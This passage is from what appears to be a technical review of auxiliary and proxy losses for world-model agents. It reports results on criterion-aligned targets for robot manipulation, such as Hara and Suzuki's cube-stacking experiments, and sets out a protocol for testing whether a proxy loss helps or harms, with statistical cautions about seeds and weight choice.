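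In familiar scenes, every auxiliary loss the team tested lowered success. They used a different benchmark for those scenes, so the tasks may explain part of the contrast with the altered scenes. Gradient alignment with the imitation loss also predicted poorly which auxiliary loss would help. Inverse dynamics had the most closely aligned gradient but slightly reduced success in the altered scenes, while the video prediction gradient was almost at right angles to the imitation gradient.

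### Choosing targets that decide success

Changing the weight of a proxy loss won't help if its target leaves out what the task requires. Some language-agent methods therefore select or rewrite the targets. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the policy's later responses to select which parts of an observation to predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) prompts the policy to describe what it understands and is unsure of, then builds training targets from the answers. These targets worked better than next-observation prediction across the text environments tested, although all the trained models came from one family.

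*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) points out that PaW and similar methods still judge a prediction by how well it matches the real observation. Its WM-PPO method instead uses a separate model to predict the result of each candidate action and a value function to score those results.

Robot tasks often come with an explicit definition of success, which can supply the training target. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) uses LeWM, which plans by finding actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of a goal image. In the paper's cube-stacking task, the hand must finish within 2 cm of its goal position and the cubes within 4 cm of theirs. But a linear probe on LeWM's latent state recovered the hand's position with a median error of about 3.2 cm. A planner that relies on distances between such states may therefore fail to distinguish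 success from a near miss.

Their remedy adds a linear head W for each quantity p in the success criterion:

L = L_model + λ ( ‖W z − p‖² + ‖W ẑ − p‖² )

The equation shows one quantity and omits the averages over frames and dimensions. The same head reads both the encoder's output z and the predicted latent state ẑ, because the planner compares the two. The designer deletes the head after training, so planning works as before. With the hand's position as the target, the probe's error fell to 0.14 cm.

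Hara and Suzuki compared each model with the original on the same 2,000 trials. The last three columns give the change in success rate in percentage points:

| Task | Original success | Hand as target | Object as target | Both as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 30.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 | +5.1 |
| Insert a coffee pod | 34.0% | 0.0 | +3.9 | −0.6 |
| Move a cube | 68.5% | +0.3 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
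| Push a T-shaped block | 91.5% | +2.0 | +0.2 | +3.5 |

For the stacking task, the middle two columns average large gains with large losses. Training on the hand alone raised success by 5.9 points when only the hand had to move, but lowered it by 8.2 points when the robot also had to move a cube. Training on the objects alone had the opposite effect. Training on the hand alone also raised the probe's error for the bottom cube from 0.96 to 3.49 cm. The hand target may have displaced other information, but Hara and Suzuki do not establish what caused the lower success rates.

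Being able to recover the right quantity from the latent state does not guarantee better task performance. In a version built on V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder with fixed weights, supervising the hand position cut its prediction error from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but stacking success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Neither of two other distance measures tried in the planner restored the original success rate.

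Most of these comparisons use one training seed for each version, so the 2,000 trials measure how consistently one trained model beats another, but not how much luck in training contributed. Across five stacking models trained with both targets, which differed in weight or seed, the gain ranged from 1.4 to 11.4 points.

Criterion-aligned targets address a loss that barely depends on the variables that matter most for the task. They require privileged labels, such as the true position of every relevant object in the training images. A simulator can record these, but a real robot would need motion capture or an estimator to locate the objects. The labels may also help little with a task that depends on different quantities.

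### Comparing agents with and without the proxy

Before adding any of these safeguards, a designer can test whether the proxy is doing harm. The test compares three kinds of agent:

1. An agent with no auxiliary loss, whose encoder learns only from the reward.
2. An agent with a detached encoder, which learns only from the proxy.
3. Jointly trained agents at several auxiliary weights, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10.

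Everything else should stay the same, including the image augmentation, the amount of experience and the number of updates. The measure should be return in the real environment, because Hara and Suzuki's V-JEPA 2 result shows that a better probe score can accompany worse control.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training is best at a moderate weight | The proxy helps, but too much of it hurts | Keep that weight, or test a schedule |
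| The detached agent does well, but joint training does worse at every weight | The two losses interfere in the shared encoder | Keep the encoder detached, or test projection |
| The detached agent does poorly, and joint training does worse than no proxy at every weight | The proxy neglects or removes something the task needs | Change the target or the augmentation |
| The agents do equally well | The proxy may be unnecessary for this task | Test with less data or rarer rewards |

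These interpretations are tentative because one result can have several causes. For example, testing a wider latent would help check whether limited capacity is the cause. If joint training does best, training another agent with shuffled targets can show whether the predictions need to be correct or whether any extra training signal would work as well.

The test should cover several tasks, because the same loss can help one and hurt another, as self-prediction did with walking quadrupeds and dogs. If the agent will face changed conditions, the test should include those too, since video prediction helped robots only in unfamiliar scenes.

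Detecting small effects requires more seeds than many studies use. PaW has a standard deviation of 2.7 points on ALFWorld, so with about ten seeds per version, the standard error of a difference would be 1.2 points, half of the 2.4-point gain from PaW's schedule.

Trying several weights also gives joint training more chances to score well by luck. If four weights were equally good and each average had an independent error of 1 point, the highest-scoring weight would still appear about 1 point better than it was. Choosing the weight on one set of seeds and running the final comparison on new ones avoids this bias.
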